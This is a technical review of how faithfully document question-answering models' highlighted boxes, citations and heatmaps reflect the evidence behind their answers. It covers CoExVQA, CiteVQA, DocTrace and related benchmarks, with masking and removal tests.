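| Method | Adjusted vector | When H = 0 |
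|---|---|---|
| Linear | E ⊙ (αH + 1 − α) | Multiplied by 1 − α, which is 0.9 at the start of training |
| Residual | H ⊙ T + (1 − H) ⊙ E | Unchanged |
| Spatial attention | E ⊙ (1 + αa) | Unchanged |
| FiLM (chosen) | E ⊙ (1 + s(H)) + t(H) | Rescaled and shifted |

None of these methods is designed to block a patch. FiLM would erase the contents of an irrelevant patch only if every value of s(0) were −1, and the training loss doesn't require that. Even then, traces of the patch would remain in other vectors, because the encoder has already mixed information across the page. The model's predicted box can therefore depend on text that the heatmap leaves dark. Indrehus and colleagues rely on masking experiments to argue that the model still depends on the heatmap.

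A stricter design could blank out the irrelevant patches and encode the page again before predicting the box, much as CoExVQA does with the crop. The box would then depend only on what the heatmap left visible. But the model would still have to process the whole page to produce the heatmap, so its choice of which patches to keep would be unexplained.

### Correct answers from incomplete boxes

The design guarantees only that the decoder sees no pixels outside the region. The decoder also receives the question and can draw on what it learned in training. This matters because CoExVQA's boxes cover only 70% of the gold region on average when its answers are correct.

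Some of the missing 30% is harmless, since the gold regions include margins and often extend over a whole line. In other cases the box cuts off part of the answer. When asked who was presenting certificates, CoExVQA correctly answered "Mr. John A. Welch" from a box that covered only part of the gold region. The box may also contain another copy of the answer. For example, it may contain a company's name beside the signature when the gold region marks that name in the letterhead. The model can still get the answer from the box in all these cases.

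Restricting a model to the region doesn't stop it from guessing the answer from the question. One DocVQA question asks what greatly reduces serious risks to your health, according to the Surgeon General's warning. CoExVQA answered "quitting smoking", with its box in the right place, but a model trained on thousands of pages from the tobacco industry might well give that answer from a blank crop. The decoder can produce an answer without reading it in the region, as it did when it gave a bill total of "$1,000.00" from a box with no readable text. That guess was wrong, but a lucky guess would be counted as correct.

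Coverage can't distinguish lucky guesses from answers read from another copy, since both can have a coverage of zero. Running the model on blank crops with the same questions would estimate how many it can answer correctly without evidence from the page.

### Is a box still better than a map computed afterwards?

Defenders of bottlenecks can accept these limits and still prefer a box. Indrehus and colleagues object that methods such as Grad-CAM do not guarantee that the highlighted features are the ones the model used. An attention map can highlight the wrong line while the model answers from the right one. This can't happen in CoExVQA, because its decoder reads only what is inside the box. That advantage holds for every question without further experiments.

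This kind of explanation is most useful for finding errors. Jacovi and Goldberg note that a highlight should help a developer tell whether a model looked in the wrong place or misread the right one. CoExVQA's boxes do this well. A developer might try a higher resolution to fix the misread "10,646", but would need to improve how the model chooses its box to fix the Virginia Slims answer.

The box is less useful to someone who wants to dispute a decision. If a customer complains that the model ignored a line on an invoice, the box shows only that the decoder didn't read it. The selector may have used that line to choose the box, or may have missed it. Jacovi and Goldberg make the same point about text highlights, noting that it can be impossible to verify a claim that some unhighlighted words didn't matter.

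A clerk who receives "$180,000" with a tight box around it can check the digits immediately, but has to look at the rest of the page to find out whether they are the total.

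## Can a model answer correctly and highlight the wrong place?

Unlike CoExVQA's decoder, a general vision-language model has the whole document available when it answers, so it can take an answer from one place and draw its box around another.

In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) give an example from a services contract. The question asks what a technical lead and a programmer would cost per hour in each optional renewal year. GPT-5.4 answered correctly, with rates for the technical lead rising from $170 to $194. But its evidence box was on another pricing table, which lists $145 for the first year instead of $170. A reader can therefore tell, without experimenting on the model, that it must have got its figures from somewhere else. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the same answer and cited the right table.

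### Scoring the answer and the citation together

CiteVQA has 1,897 questions about 711 English and Chinese PDFs that average 41 pages. The model has to write a box after each piece of evidence it cites, and each box should enclose a complete paragraph, table, figure or note. An automatic procedure masks candidate elements one at a time to determine which are necessary for the answer.

Each reply gets three scores. A judge model, Qwen3-VL-235B, marks the answer from 0 to 5 (Ans) and also marks how well the cited regions support it (Rel). Recall (Rec) is the share of necessary elements that one of the model's boxes matches with an IoU of at least 0.5. Strict Attributed Accuracy (SAA) combines them:

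SAA = 1 if Ans ≥ 4 and (Rel ≥ 4 or Rec ≥ 0.6), and 0 otherwise

When asked how much the energy gap of a niobium compound widens, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly subtracted 0.14 from 0.40 electronvolts. Its boxes matched only half of the necessary evidence, so Rec was 0.5, but the judge gave the citations a 4 and the reply passed. This second route lets a model get credit for good evidence outside the annotated regions. Neither route tests how the model reached its answer, so SAA measures whether the answer is right and the citation plausible.

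Ma and colleagues tested 20 models. The table shows seven of them, with all scores out of 100. The last column is the share of necessary pages that the model cited.

| Model | Answer score | SAA | Recall | Right page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0 | 66.0 | 87.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 65.4 | 45.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 | 31.0 | 83.4 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 | 7.7 | 49.9 |
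| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.6 | 17.3 | 5.3 | 47.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 31.1 |

Qwen3.6-Plus answered about as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its SAA was less than a quarter as high. Among open models, whose weights anyone can download, Qwen3-VL-235B scored highest at 22.5. CiteVQA appeared in May 2026 and stronger models have come out since, so these scores don't show how well the current best models cite their evidence.

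Subtracting SAA from the answer score doesn't give the share of correct answers with a bad citation, because the answer score averages marks while SAA counts questions. Ten answers marked 4 average 80 out of 100, and all ten are good enough for SAA. Five answers marked 5 and five marked 3 also average 80, but only the five marked 5 are good enough.

If the judge gives only whole marks, Qwen3.6-Plus gave a good answer without an adequate citation for at least 47% of questions. It averaged 85.9, or about 4.3 out of 5. With that average, the share of good answers is lowest, at about 65%, when every good answer gets a 5 and every other answer gets a 3. Only 17.5% of the replies passed SAA, and subtracting that from 65% gives the 47% minimum.

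Liu and colleagues tested six open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters on 719 CiteVQA questions whose evidence they could verify in the original PDFs. Depending on the model, between 82% and 97% of correct answers (those with a mark of at least 4) failed SAA because the citation was wrong or missing.

Ma and colleagues also found that answers tended to be better where the citations were better, and they suggest that locating evidence precisely may help a model answer. In support, they report that giving four models only the pages containing the evidence raised answer scores by 2.0 to 5.3 points. This shows that the models benefit from having fewer pages to search, but not that writing a good box helps, since a model could read the right page equally well without writing coordinates. As with CoExVQA, good citations and good answers could occur together because some pages are easy.

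### Better boxes without better answers

Long files make citation harder, but De Grandis and colleagues found the same weakness on single pages. Their benchmark, published in September 2026, takes its test questions from seven existing sources, including DocVQA. A box counts as correct if its IoU with the gold region is at least 0.5, and extra boxes lower the resulting F1 score.

De Grandis and colleagues write that the grounding scores of the largest models rarely exceeded 35%. Qwen3-VL-32B did so on four of the seven test sets, with a best F1 of 56.7, but none of the other 14 general-purpose models reached 35 on any of them. The sixteenth model, VISA-7B, had special training in citing evidence. These are some of the results on the DocVQA questions:

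| Model | Answer accuracy | Box F1 | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 67.7 | 14.6 | 10.8 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 69.0 | 26.4 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.9 | 41.8 | 29.3 |
| VISA-7B | 60.5 | 43.2 | 22.1 |
| MAPPET-8B (Qwen3-VL-8B after fine-tuning) | 61.9 | 75.3 | 44.1 |

These figures allow a rough version of the comparison Indrehus and colleagues made for CoExVQA. If one treats the averages as shares of questions, 40% of Qwen3-VL-32B's correct answers had a correct box (29.3 ÷ 72.9), compared with 46% of its incorrect answers (12.5 ÷ 27.1). The results are similar for the other six test sets. If correct answers and correct boxes were unrelated, the share of questions with both would equal the product of the two rates. On average, that product and the reported share are both about 26%.

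CoExVQA's boxes were far better when its answers were correct than when they were wrong, while this much stronger model shows almost no gap. One reason may be that De Grandis and colleagues kept only questions for which a single region clearly stood out as evidence. This probably removed many of the hard pages where a model would get both the answer and the box wrong. Their automatic scoring may also have rejected some correct answers. Either way, the lack of a gap doesn't prove that the boxes are unfaithful.

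In another test from the same benchmark, De Grandis and colleagues gave the models the question and the correct answer and asked only for the box. Qwen3-VL-32B's F1 on DocVQA was 51.0, up from 41.8 when it wrote boxes beside its own answers, and Qwen3-VL-8B's rose from 14.6 to 27.4. These higher-scoring boxes could not explain how the models reached their answers, because the researchers had supplied the answers.

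Fine-tuning can make a model much better at drawing boxes without making it better at answering. De Grandis and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B for 24 hours on examples from their benchmark. Averaged over the seven test sets, its box F1 rose from 15 to 66, while its answer accuracy went from 60% to 59%. Training rewarded the model for matching the gold regions, which another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, had helped to determine. It did not test whether the fine-tuned model used those regions for its own answers.

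### Wrong evidence or wrong coordinates?

A box in the wrong place can mean that the model relied on the wrong evidence, or that it read the right passage and then wrote the wrong coordinates. Ma and colleagues tried to separate these cases by sorting the replies that failed SAA. Between 35% and 52% of the failures, depending on the model, were correct answers that cited the wrong page or the wrong element. Imprecise boxes accounted for only 1% to 5%, and the rest were wrong answers. They conclude that the models do cite the wrong evidence.

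The sorting rules don't support such a firm conclusion. A reply with no box counts as citing the wrong page. A box on the right page counts as citing the wrong element if its IoU with the necessary evidence is below 0.3 and the overlap is less than half the area of the smaller region. Suppose a paragraph is 60 pixels high and the model draws a box of the right size 50 pixels too low. The overlap is 10 pixels high, so the IoU is 10 ÷ 110, or 0.09, and the overlap is a sixth of either region. This box counts as citing the wrong element, although an error in the vertical coordinates alone would explain it.

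The effect of image resolution also suggests that writing the position is a separate difficulty. When Ma and colleagues halved the number of pixels per page for Qwen3-VL-235B, its SAA fell from 22.5 to 11.8, but its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8, so the text was evidently still legible enough for most answers. Open models received shrunken pages throughout the main test, while Gemini and the GPT models received full-resolution pages or the original PDF, which may explain part of their lead.

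In a July 2026 study, Liu and colleagues had the same six models quote, word for word, the passages that supported their answers instead of giving box coordinates. For a table or figure, a model could quote a cell, a caption or a note. A layout program split each document into blocks such as paragraphs and tables, typically 388 of them. A separate search model then matched each quote to the most similar block, and that block's position served as the citation.

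Recall rose from at most 8% to between 26% and 47%. The share of good answers without an adequate citation fell from 82–97% to 39–65%, and answer scores changed by no more than 2.3 points for five of the six models. Much of the failure therefore came from the coordinates. Some models often didn't write them. Qwen3-VL-30B gave a usable box in only a third of its replies, and in the others it usually described the location in words, such as a page number or the title of a table.

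But the method with quotes also includes a layout program and a search model, either of which could account for its results. Liu and colleagues therefore ran several controls. In one, they moved each written box to the block on the same page that it overlapped most. In others, they gave the search model only the question, or the question and the model's own answer, and had it return as many blocks as the model had cited with quotes. The table shows recall in percent for four of the models.

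| Model | Written box | Box moved to a block | Search by question | Search by question and answer | Quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.3 | 9.8 | 27.1 | 38.4 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 7.8 | 22.9 | 25.8 | 40.5 | 44.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.3 | 6.5 | 29.1 | 41.8 | 29.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 7.8 | 23.5 | 27.3 | 42.8 | 44.5 |

Moving the boxes helped, so some of them had been close to the right element. Searching with the question alone did better still, though it uses nothing from the answering model except the number of citations. Adding the model's answer to the search brought recall to roughly the level of the quotes, and well above it for Gemma-3-12B.

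Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that the text a model writes indicates where its evidence is. The words of an answer help to find a passage that supports it, but the model may not have used that passage. If a model knows from training what "AMA" stands for, a search for its answer, "American Medical Association", will still find the line with the full name. The search model took no part in answering, so a good match can't show what the answer depended on.

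A quote is somewhat better evidence. An exact quote of an unusual table row shows that the model read the row, since it could hardly have copied it otherwise. But the model may have chosen the row after reaching its answer. It can also invent a quote, and the search model will still return a plausible-looking block for it.

Switching to quotes left a large problem, because between 39% and 65% of good answers still had no adequate citation. Most of the missing evidence was never quoted. To reduce this, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B with a reward that a judge model computes from the answer and images of the cited blocks:

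reward = (answer mark ÷ 5) × (relevance mark + coverage mark) ÷ 10

Each mark ranges from 0 to 5. An answer marked 5 whose citations earn 4 for relevance and 2 for coverage gets a reward of 0.6. After training, the share of good answers without an adequate citation fell from 41% to 28%. The model also cited more than twice as many regions, and when Liu and colleagues limited it to the number it cited before training, its advantage in recall disappeared. The reward depends on how well the judge thinks the citations support the answer, so an excellent citation would earn full marks even if the model had not used it.

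### What attention shows about the written box

Coordinates can also disagree with the model's own attention. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ConFoThinking*, studied Qwen3-VL-8B on V\*Bench, the benchmark of small objects in photographs. The model could write a box and then zoom in on it. They selected cases in which the box had an IoU below 0.1 with the correct region and the answer was wrong. For each layer, they calculated how strongly attention concentrated on a region R:

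concentration on R = mean attention per patch in R ÷ mean attention per patch in the whole image

In the middle layers, concentration was higher on the correct region than on the box the model eventually wrote. In the late layers, it shifted to the written box. Pixel Reasoner, a model trained to zoom in on images, showed the same pattern. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had located the evidence but lost it while producing the coordinates.

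This is a plausible account of the wrong boxes, but it doesn't explain why the answers were also wrong. The model may have failed because it zoomed in on the wrong place. Attention alone also doesn't show that the model used what it attended to. The study excluded correct answers with wrong boxes, so it provides no direct evidence about them.

Using a heatmap instead of a written box still requires choosing which layer's attention to show. Wu and colleagues looked for the layer in which attention to the correct region was strongest. In Qwen3-VL-8B, this was most often layer 22, but only for 19.3% of the images, so a highlight taken from one fixed layer would often miss the best signal. They used annotated boxes to train the model to concentrate its attention in that layer, and added a small detector that turns the heatmap into a box. With these boxes, accuracy on V\*Bench was 92.1%, compared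 with 86.4% when the model zoomed in on boxes it had written itself and 84.3% without zooming. The new boxes are more useful for answering, but the training changed where the model attends, which is what a heatmap is supposed to reveal.

In *VisProve* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the model predicts an internal box for each token it writes, reads visual features from that area and uses them to adjust the vector from which it produces the token. The reader never sees this box. The model writes the coordinates in its reply separately, as ordinary text, and they can differ from the internal box. The adjustment is also small by design, limited to 3% of the vector's length before a further scaling step. A reader would need the internal box to know which region influenced the answer through this adjustment, and even that box would not show what the model had already taken from the full pages.

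VisProve also labels how each region supports the answer. A region can contain the answer directly (quotation), contain details that the answer condenses (compression), or support a calculation or comparison (inference). The distinction is useful because each type has to be checked differently. A reader can verify a quoted figure by looking at it, but has to redo the subtraction if the answer is a difference between two figures.

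Wei and colleagues tested the model on 409 questions about complete scientific papers. Its F1 score was 75.7 for pages and 53.2 for sections, but only 5.5 for typed evidence, compared with 3.5 for the same underlying model with ordinary fine-tuning. Quotations make up 77% of the annotated regions, so a model could get most of the types right by always choosing that label, and placing the boxes is probably the main difficulty. The model generates the label as text, just as it does the coordinates, so it could call a region a quotation even if it had worked out or remembered the answer some other way.

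### The right place and the wrong answer

The opposite mismatch is also common. In *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) tested four older models, including LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, on questions about text in photographs. They had boxes around the correct answers. Because some parts of an image attract attention whatever the question is, they divided each question's attention map by the map for a general request to describe the image. They then compared the total attention inside the correct box with the average for boxes of the same size elsewhere in the image.

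In most layers, the correct box received clearly more attention than the average box, and to a similar degree whether the model answered correctly or not. Much of the difficulty was in seeing small details. When the text took up less than 0.5% of the image, LLaVA-1.5 answered 39% of the questions correctly. Adding an enlarged crop of the correct region raised this to 70%. For GPT-4o, the only then-recent commercial model tested this way, accuracy rose from 66% to 76%.

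These were averages over thousands of photographs, so they don't show that the models found the right place every time. But they are consistent with what Zeng and colleagues found for pages of text.

The answer and the region can each be right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Here a region is right if it matches the gold region.

| Answer | Region | Example | What it shows | What it leaves open |
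|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Gemini 3.1 Pro cites the table of renewal rates | A reader can confirm the answer there | Whether the model got the answer there |
| Right | Wrong | GPT-5.4 cites a table with different rates | The cited rates are not the source of the answer | Whether the model read the right table |
| Wrong | Right | CoExVQA writes "10,646" for "10,596" | The model can locate the evidence | For a model that sees the whole page, whether it misread the region or used another |
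| Wrong | Wrong | CoExVQA copies the Virginia Slims line | The region doesn't support the accepted answer | Whether the region explains the wrong answer |

A correct answer with the wrong region highlighted can be strong evidence against faithfulness, as in the contract example, but only if the answer can't have come from that region. This is easy to see when the region is blank or contains different figures. If the region contains another copy of the answer, the model may have read it there.

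When the answer and the highlighted region are both wrong, the region may still explain the answer, as CoExVQA's box on the Virginia Slims line probably does. A general model's box could do the same, for example if the model answers with last year's total and the box marks that figure.

### Should the region count towards the score?

SAA is one way to make the region count towards the score. Nourbakhsh, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *Where is this coming from?*, had already proposed a more flexible score for document question answering. They object that the usual metrics can treat an invented answer the same as one based on the document. ANLS has this weakness. Their score also depends on what kind of information the answer is and where it appears in the document, and users can adjust it to their priorities. They checked it against human judgments and report that it better reflects how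 robust a model is.

A combined score makes sense for choosing a system whose answers people will have to check. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-Plus have almost the same answer scores, but an auditor would find the right evidence far more often with GPT-5.4. An adjustable score also suits different uses better than SAA's fixed thresholds, since a wrong citation may be a nuisance in a casual search but unacceptable in a legal file.

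## Does the answer change when the region is removed or kept alone?

Changing the page can test whether the cited region affected the answer. Erasing the region tests whether it was necessary for the answer, and keeping only the region tests whether it was sufficient. Scores that combine a correct answer with a good citation don't test whether the region had any effect.

The usual control for removal is to erase an equal area elsewhere on a fresh copy of the page. Suppose erasing the highlighted regions changes 40 of 100 answers. If erasing equal areas elsewhere changes 5, the highlighted regions contained something the model needed. If it changes 38, erasing the highlighted regions had little more effect than erasing arbitrary ones.

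The control area should also contain about as much text as the highlighted region. Erasing a blank margin removes no information, so almost any highlight on text would look important by comparison. For a highlighted amount in a table, another amount in the same table would be a fair control.

The three runs can produce several patterns:

| Region kept alone | Region removed | Equal area removed elsewhere | Likely explanation |
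|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | New answer | Same answer | The model relied on the region |
| Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | The model guessed, or could also find the answer elsewhere |
| Same answer | New answer | New answer | The model may be reacting to any damage to the page |
| New answer | New answer | Same answer | The model used the region but needed more, or the nearly empty page confused it |

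### An early test on photographs

Reich and colleagues combined the two interventions in a metric called Faithful & Plausible Visual Grounding (FPVG). A model answers each question about a photograph three times, using all the objects that a detection program found, only the relevant ones, and only the irrelevant ones. The answer counts as well grounded if

answer(relevant only) = answer(all) and answer(irrelevant only) ≠ answer(all)

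FPVG is the share of questions that meet both conditions. The interventions test faithfulness, while plausibility comes from annotations of which objects matter for the question.

The metric compares answers because probabilities can be misleading. Suppose a model gives "blue" a probability of 0.40 both with all objects and with only the relevant ones, but "green" rises from 0.30 to 0.45 when only the relevant ones are kept. The sufficiency score is a perfect 0, even though the answer has changed. Conversely, "blue" could fall from 0.95 to 0.50 when the relevant objects are removed and remain the answer. Reich and colleagues found both kinds of mismatch in a real model.

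They tested a range of models on GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs. These are the results for three of them, in percent:

| Model | Accuracy, all objects | Accuracy, relevant only | Accuracy, irrelevant only | FPVG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR+ | 70.0 | 71.8 | 50.2 | 26.4 |
| UpDn | 58.0 | 58.5 | 44.3 | 25.4 |
| VLR | 57.4 | 61.3 | 36.0 | 36.2 |

OSCAR+ was the most accurate model, but it answered half the questions correctly without the relevant objects, presumably by giving common answers. Only 29% of its correct answers were well grounded. VLR, which members of the same team designed to prioritize grounding, had the highest FPVG but was much less accurate.

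To test whether FPVG measures faithfulness, the team removed objects from UpDn's input one at a time and ranked them by how much the score of the original answer fell. The relevant objects matched the top of this ranking in 30% of well-grounded cases and 16% of the others. This supports the metric, but the test is not fully independent because FPVG also deletes objects. With Grad-CAM's ranking, the figures were only 10% and 9%.

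FPVG has no control that removes an equal number of other objects. It also tests the objects that annotators chose, not a region that the model highlighted. Applying the formula to a document model's evidence region would test only faithfulness, and someone would have to judge separately whether the region is plausible.

### What masking CoExVQA's heatmap tests

Indrehus and colleagues tested the heatmap that CoExVQA uses to choose its answer box. They set to zero the part of the predicted heatmap that overlapped with its training target, the ColSmol relevance map, and then had the trained model predict the box and write the answer. In a second version, they also masked the vectors of the same patches. For comparison, they masked patches outside the overlap.

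They varied the probability of masking each patch. The table shows accuracy on DocVQA:

| Patches masked | Heatmap only | Heatmap and vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.335 | 0.335 |
| 50% of the overlap | 0.328 | 0.328 |
| 90% of the overlap | 0.289 | 0.257 |
| All of the overlap | 0.281 | 0.175 |
| 50% of the rest | 0.334 | 0.343 |
| All of the rest | 0.323 | 0.357 |

Indrehus and colleagues conclude that the model is faithful to the heatmap. The heatmap has some influence, since zeroing the overlap lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. But the model kept 84% of its accuracy, so most of its correct answers did not depend on the heat in those patches. The much larger drop in the last column mainly shows that the patches' contents matter for finding the answer.

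The experiment tests the heatmap, not the answer box. The cropping version of CoExVQA still crops the original page, so masking the heatmap or vectors can change the answer only by changing the box. To test whether the box is necessary, one would erase its contents from the page and run the whole model again. If CoExVQA still answered "893" after the box containing that number was erased, it must have used another source or guessed.

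An outside model, ColSmol, also helped select the patches. If CoExVQA's heatmap highlights a patch that ColSmol's map does not, that patch counts as part of "the rest". Ranking patches by CoExVQA's own heatmap would have tested more directly whether CoExVQA depends on what it highlights.

The two groups of patches are not matched either. Indrehus and colleagues set the cut-off for both maps at "top-k=0.70". If this means the highest-scoring 70% of patches, the overlap covers between 40% and 70% of the page. It probably includes most of the text, because the team had cleaned the ColSmol maps to suppress blank paper and the page border. So the comparison may be mostly between text and empty space, and a heatmap that highlighted all the text on a page, whatever the question, might produce a similar result.

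The improvement from 0.335 to 0.357 is also ambiguous. Indrehus and colleagues see it as a sign that the model had correctly identified the other patches as uninformative. But if those patches had not affected the answers, masking them would have changed nothing. The gain of about 106 correct answers suggests that the patches outside the overlap were unhelpful but still influenced the original answers, by leading the model to worse boxes.

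Accuracy can greatly understate this influence. If masking corrected 200 answers and made 94 wrong, the net gain would be the same 106, even though 294 answers changed. A faithfulness test should count every changed answer.

The researchers also argue that information could not have leaked around the mask, because accuracy drops sharply at high masking rates and masking the rest has little effect. But the sharp drop is at least as consistent with leakage. The encoder has already mixed information between patches, so when half of the overlap is missing, the other half may carry enough of the missing content. Accuracy would then fall only when few patches remain.

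### Removing cited blocks from a long document

*DocTrace* (Xiang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest removal result for documents. Its system, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, scans small images of all the pages and selects those that seem relevant. A layout program divides the selected pages into blocks, such as paragraphs and tables. The model then writes a chain of evidence that cites specific blocks, followed by its answer. For a question about who sent a letter, it might cite the closing "Sincerely" and the name typed below, and conclude that this person sent it.

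Xiang and colleagues tested the citations on MMLongBench-Doc, a benchmark whose documents average 47.5 pages. They masked the cited blocks and ran the model again, then did the same with an equal number of uncited blocks.

| Blocks masked | Answers tested | Answers that changed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 319 | 264 | 82.8% |
| Uncited | 313 | 30 | 9.6% |

This is strong evidence that most of the tested answers depended on the cited blocks. Of the 363 correct answers with cited evidence, 44 did not meet the conditions for the removal test. Even if all 44 had stayed the same, 73% of the 363 answers would have changed.

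The control matches the number of blocks but not their area or type. A cited block might be a full table, while its uncited counterpart might be a page number. Some of the gap could therefore come from removing more text when the cited blocks are removed. A control with blocks of similar size and type, from the same pages, would give a better estimate of how much the citations themselves matter.

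The test covers only answers that were originally correct, so it doesn't show whether citations explain DocTrace's mistakes. It also doesn't include a run with only the cited blocks, so they might be necessary but incomplete. For example, the model might cite a number in a table but omit the column heading that identifies it.

Xiang and colleagues write that the test measures how the model's behaviour depends on its input, but does not establish that the model internally follows the chain of evidence it writes. The model might combine the cited blocks differently from how the chain describes, or reach its answer before organizing them into a chain. This limitation is minor for a reader who wants to know which parts of the document mattered, but more serious for one who wants to check the reasoning.

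### Answering from the visible part of a page

EaGERS, the grid method that Hormazábal and colleagues published in July 2025, is a keep-only test of the 30% of grid cells that it selects. The results for both grid sizes they tried are:

| Page shown to the model | Exact matches | ANLS out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole page | 71.2% | 82.9 |
| 25 cells, no margin | 64.2% | 75.3 |
| 25 cells, 15% margin | 72.7% | 82.5 |
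| 50 cells, no margin | 66.7% | 77.9 |
| 50 cells, 15% margin | 74.5% | 83.3 |

The margin brought the scores back to about the whole-page level, but it may also add a lot of area. If it extends a cell by 15% on every side, the cell's area becomes 1.69 times as large (1.3 × 1.3). If the cells don't touch, about half of the page would then be visible instead of 30%.

Hormazábal and colleagues did not run the model with randomly chosen cells. If a random half of the page were visible, a short answer would be visible about half the time, so random cells would probably score well below 83. The method must therefore usually select cells that contain the answer. A random baseline would still show how much of the score comes from the selection and how much from the large visible area.

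The scores also don't show how often the model gave the same answer both times. Exact matches rose by 3.3 points with the best setting, so at least 3.3% of answers changed, and the real share could be much higher. Because the researchers did not black out only the selected cells, the experiment can't show whether the model needed those cells when it answered from the whole page.

### Measuring how much less likely the answer becomes

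Counting changed answers misses cases where a model gives the same answer with much lower probability. De Grandis and colleagues measure this drop with MAPPET, the method they used to create the gold regions for their benchmark. MAPPET masks each paragraph, table or picture in turn and calculates how much less likely a given answer becomes.

It uses perplexity, which is low when a model considers a text likely. For an answer of N tokens, where pᵢ is the probability of the i-th token given the page, the question and the tokens before it,

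perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σᵢ log pᵢ)

The score of a page element is

score = log(perplexity with the element masked) − log(perplexity with the full page)

Suppose the answer is "Vanderbilt University", with each word counting as one token. These invented probabilities show the calculation:

| Masked element | "Vanderbilt" | "University" | Perplexity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.80 | 1.18 | – |
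| Line with the name | 0.30 | 0.60 | 2.36 | 0.69 |
| Another paragraph | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.22 | 0.03 |

Masking the line with the name doubles the perplexity, so the line's score is the natural logarithm of 2, or about 0.69. MAPPET would choose this line as the evidence. MAPPET keeps an example only if the top score is at least 0.1 and exceeds the next-highest score by at least 0.1. These thresholds remove examples where no element matters much or where the top two matter about equally.

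Averaging over tokens can make a decisive element look less important. De Grandis and colleagues had a model rewrite short answers as fuller ones before scoring them. In "The name of the university is Vanderbilt University", perhaps only "Vanderbilt" depends on the page. If its probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30, its log probability falls by 1.10. If the other seven words are unaffected, the score is 1.10 ÷ 8, or 0.14, barely above the threshold. In practice, rewriting doesn't seem to have made the results worse, since MAPPET's choices agreed with human annotators more often when it used the rewritten answers, at least among the examples that survived filtering.

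MAPPET measures support for the dataset's answer rather than the answer the model would have given. Explaining the model's own answer, including a wrong one, would require scoring that answer instead. This is possible but takes an additional run for every element on the page.

De Grandis and colleagues then carried out keep-only, removal and control runs on 1,600 examples. They used Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had selected the regions, and InternVL2.5-8B, which had not. The table shows the average change in log-probability per token compared with the full page:

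| Change to the page | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only the evidence kept | +0.061 | +0.107 |
| Evidence masked | −0.914 | −0.714 |
| Random area of the same size masked | −0.232 | −0.178 |

A change of −0.714 means the probability of a typical token fell to about 49% of its original value. Masking a random area reduced it only to about 84%. Removing the evidence made the answer less likely in 89% of cases for InternVL2.5-8B and 99% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

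The result for InternVL2.5-8B is more convincing than the one for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, because MAPPET chose regions that made Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer less likely when masked, so that model was almost certain to do well. The agreement between the two models suggests that the regions contain information that different models can use. But neither model wrote these regions itself, so the agreement doesn't show that a box written by either one would pass the same test.

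The effect of the random control also varies by document type. On slides, masking a random area had about half the effect of masking the evidence for Qwen2.5-VL-7B (−0.458 against −0.938), probably because slide elements are large, so a random area of the same size often overlaps the evidence. A control area that avoids the evidence would be easier to interpret.

### Swapping a crop while the text stays the same

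Some models can zoom in on parts of an image while they reason. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* tests whether the crops matter by replacing each one with a crop from the wrong place. The replacement has an IoU below 0.1 with the original box. The model's written reasoning stays the same, and the effect is

visual effect = accuracy with wrong crops − accuracy with original crops

For two such models, DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, accuracy on V\*Bench barely changed. Adding mistakes to the written reasoning had a much larger effect. The paper concludes that the models largely ignore the visual evidence.

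The swap alone does not support such a strong conclusion. Suppose a model zooms in on a sign, reads its color from the crop, writes "The sign is green" and answers "green". Replacing the crop afterwards leaves that sentence in place, so the model will probably answer "green" again. Changing the sentence to "The sign is red" will probably change the answer. The model would therefore produce the pattern the paper reports even though it used the crop. A fairer test would let the model rewrite its reasoning after it receives the wrong crop.

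Comparing accuracy, as CoExVQA's masking study does, can also miss answer changes that cancel out. McNemar's test, which the paper uses to check statistical significance, would not detect them either, because it tests for an imbalance between newly wrong and newly correct answers.

A keep-only test with a different model better supports the paper's conclusion. GPT-4o received only the crops and often could not answer the question. If a crop lacks the necessary information, the original model can't have gotten its answer from it. When GPT-4o succeeds, however, this shows only that the crop contains the answer, and the original model may still have used the full image.

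The paper proposes two training rewards, one for crops from which a judge model can answer correctly and one for keeping the crops small. These rewards should make the crops more useful to a reader, but they don't directly require the model being trained to use the crops, so one would still have to repeat the swap after training.

### Are masked pages too unfamiliar?

The main objection to all these tests is that a partly erased page may be unlike anything the model saw in training. The model's answer could then change even if the erased part was irrelevant, and a faithful region could fail the test when it is kept alone.

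Given only the gold region, CoExVQA scored an ANLS of 0.87 when the region was cropped and enlarged, but 0.54 when it stayed in place with the rest of the page masked. Exact accuracy was 78% on the crops and 28% on the masked pages. A keep-only test on masked pages would therefore have rejected many regions that contained the answer.

Unfamiliar input doesn't explain the whole gap, because the model had trained on masked pages before it scored 0.54. The comparison with a version in which only the decoder was trained is more informative:

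| Gold region shown as | Only the decoder trained | Whole model trained |
|---|---|---|
| Masked page | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Enlarged crop | 0.79 | 0.87 |

Training the encoder as well doubled the score on masked pages but added only 0.08 on crops. This suggests that the encoder initially had particular trouble with masked pages. The remaining gap of 0.33 is probably due more to text size.

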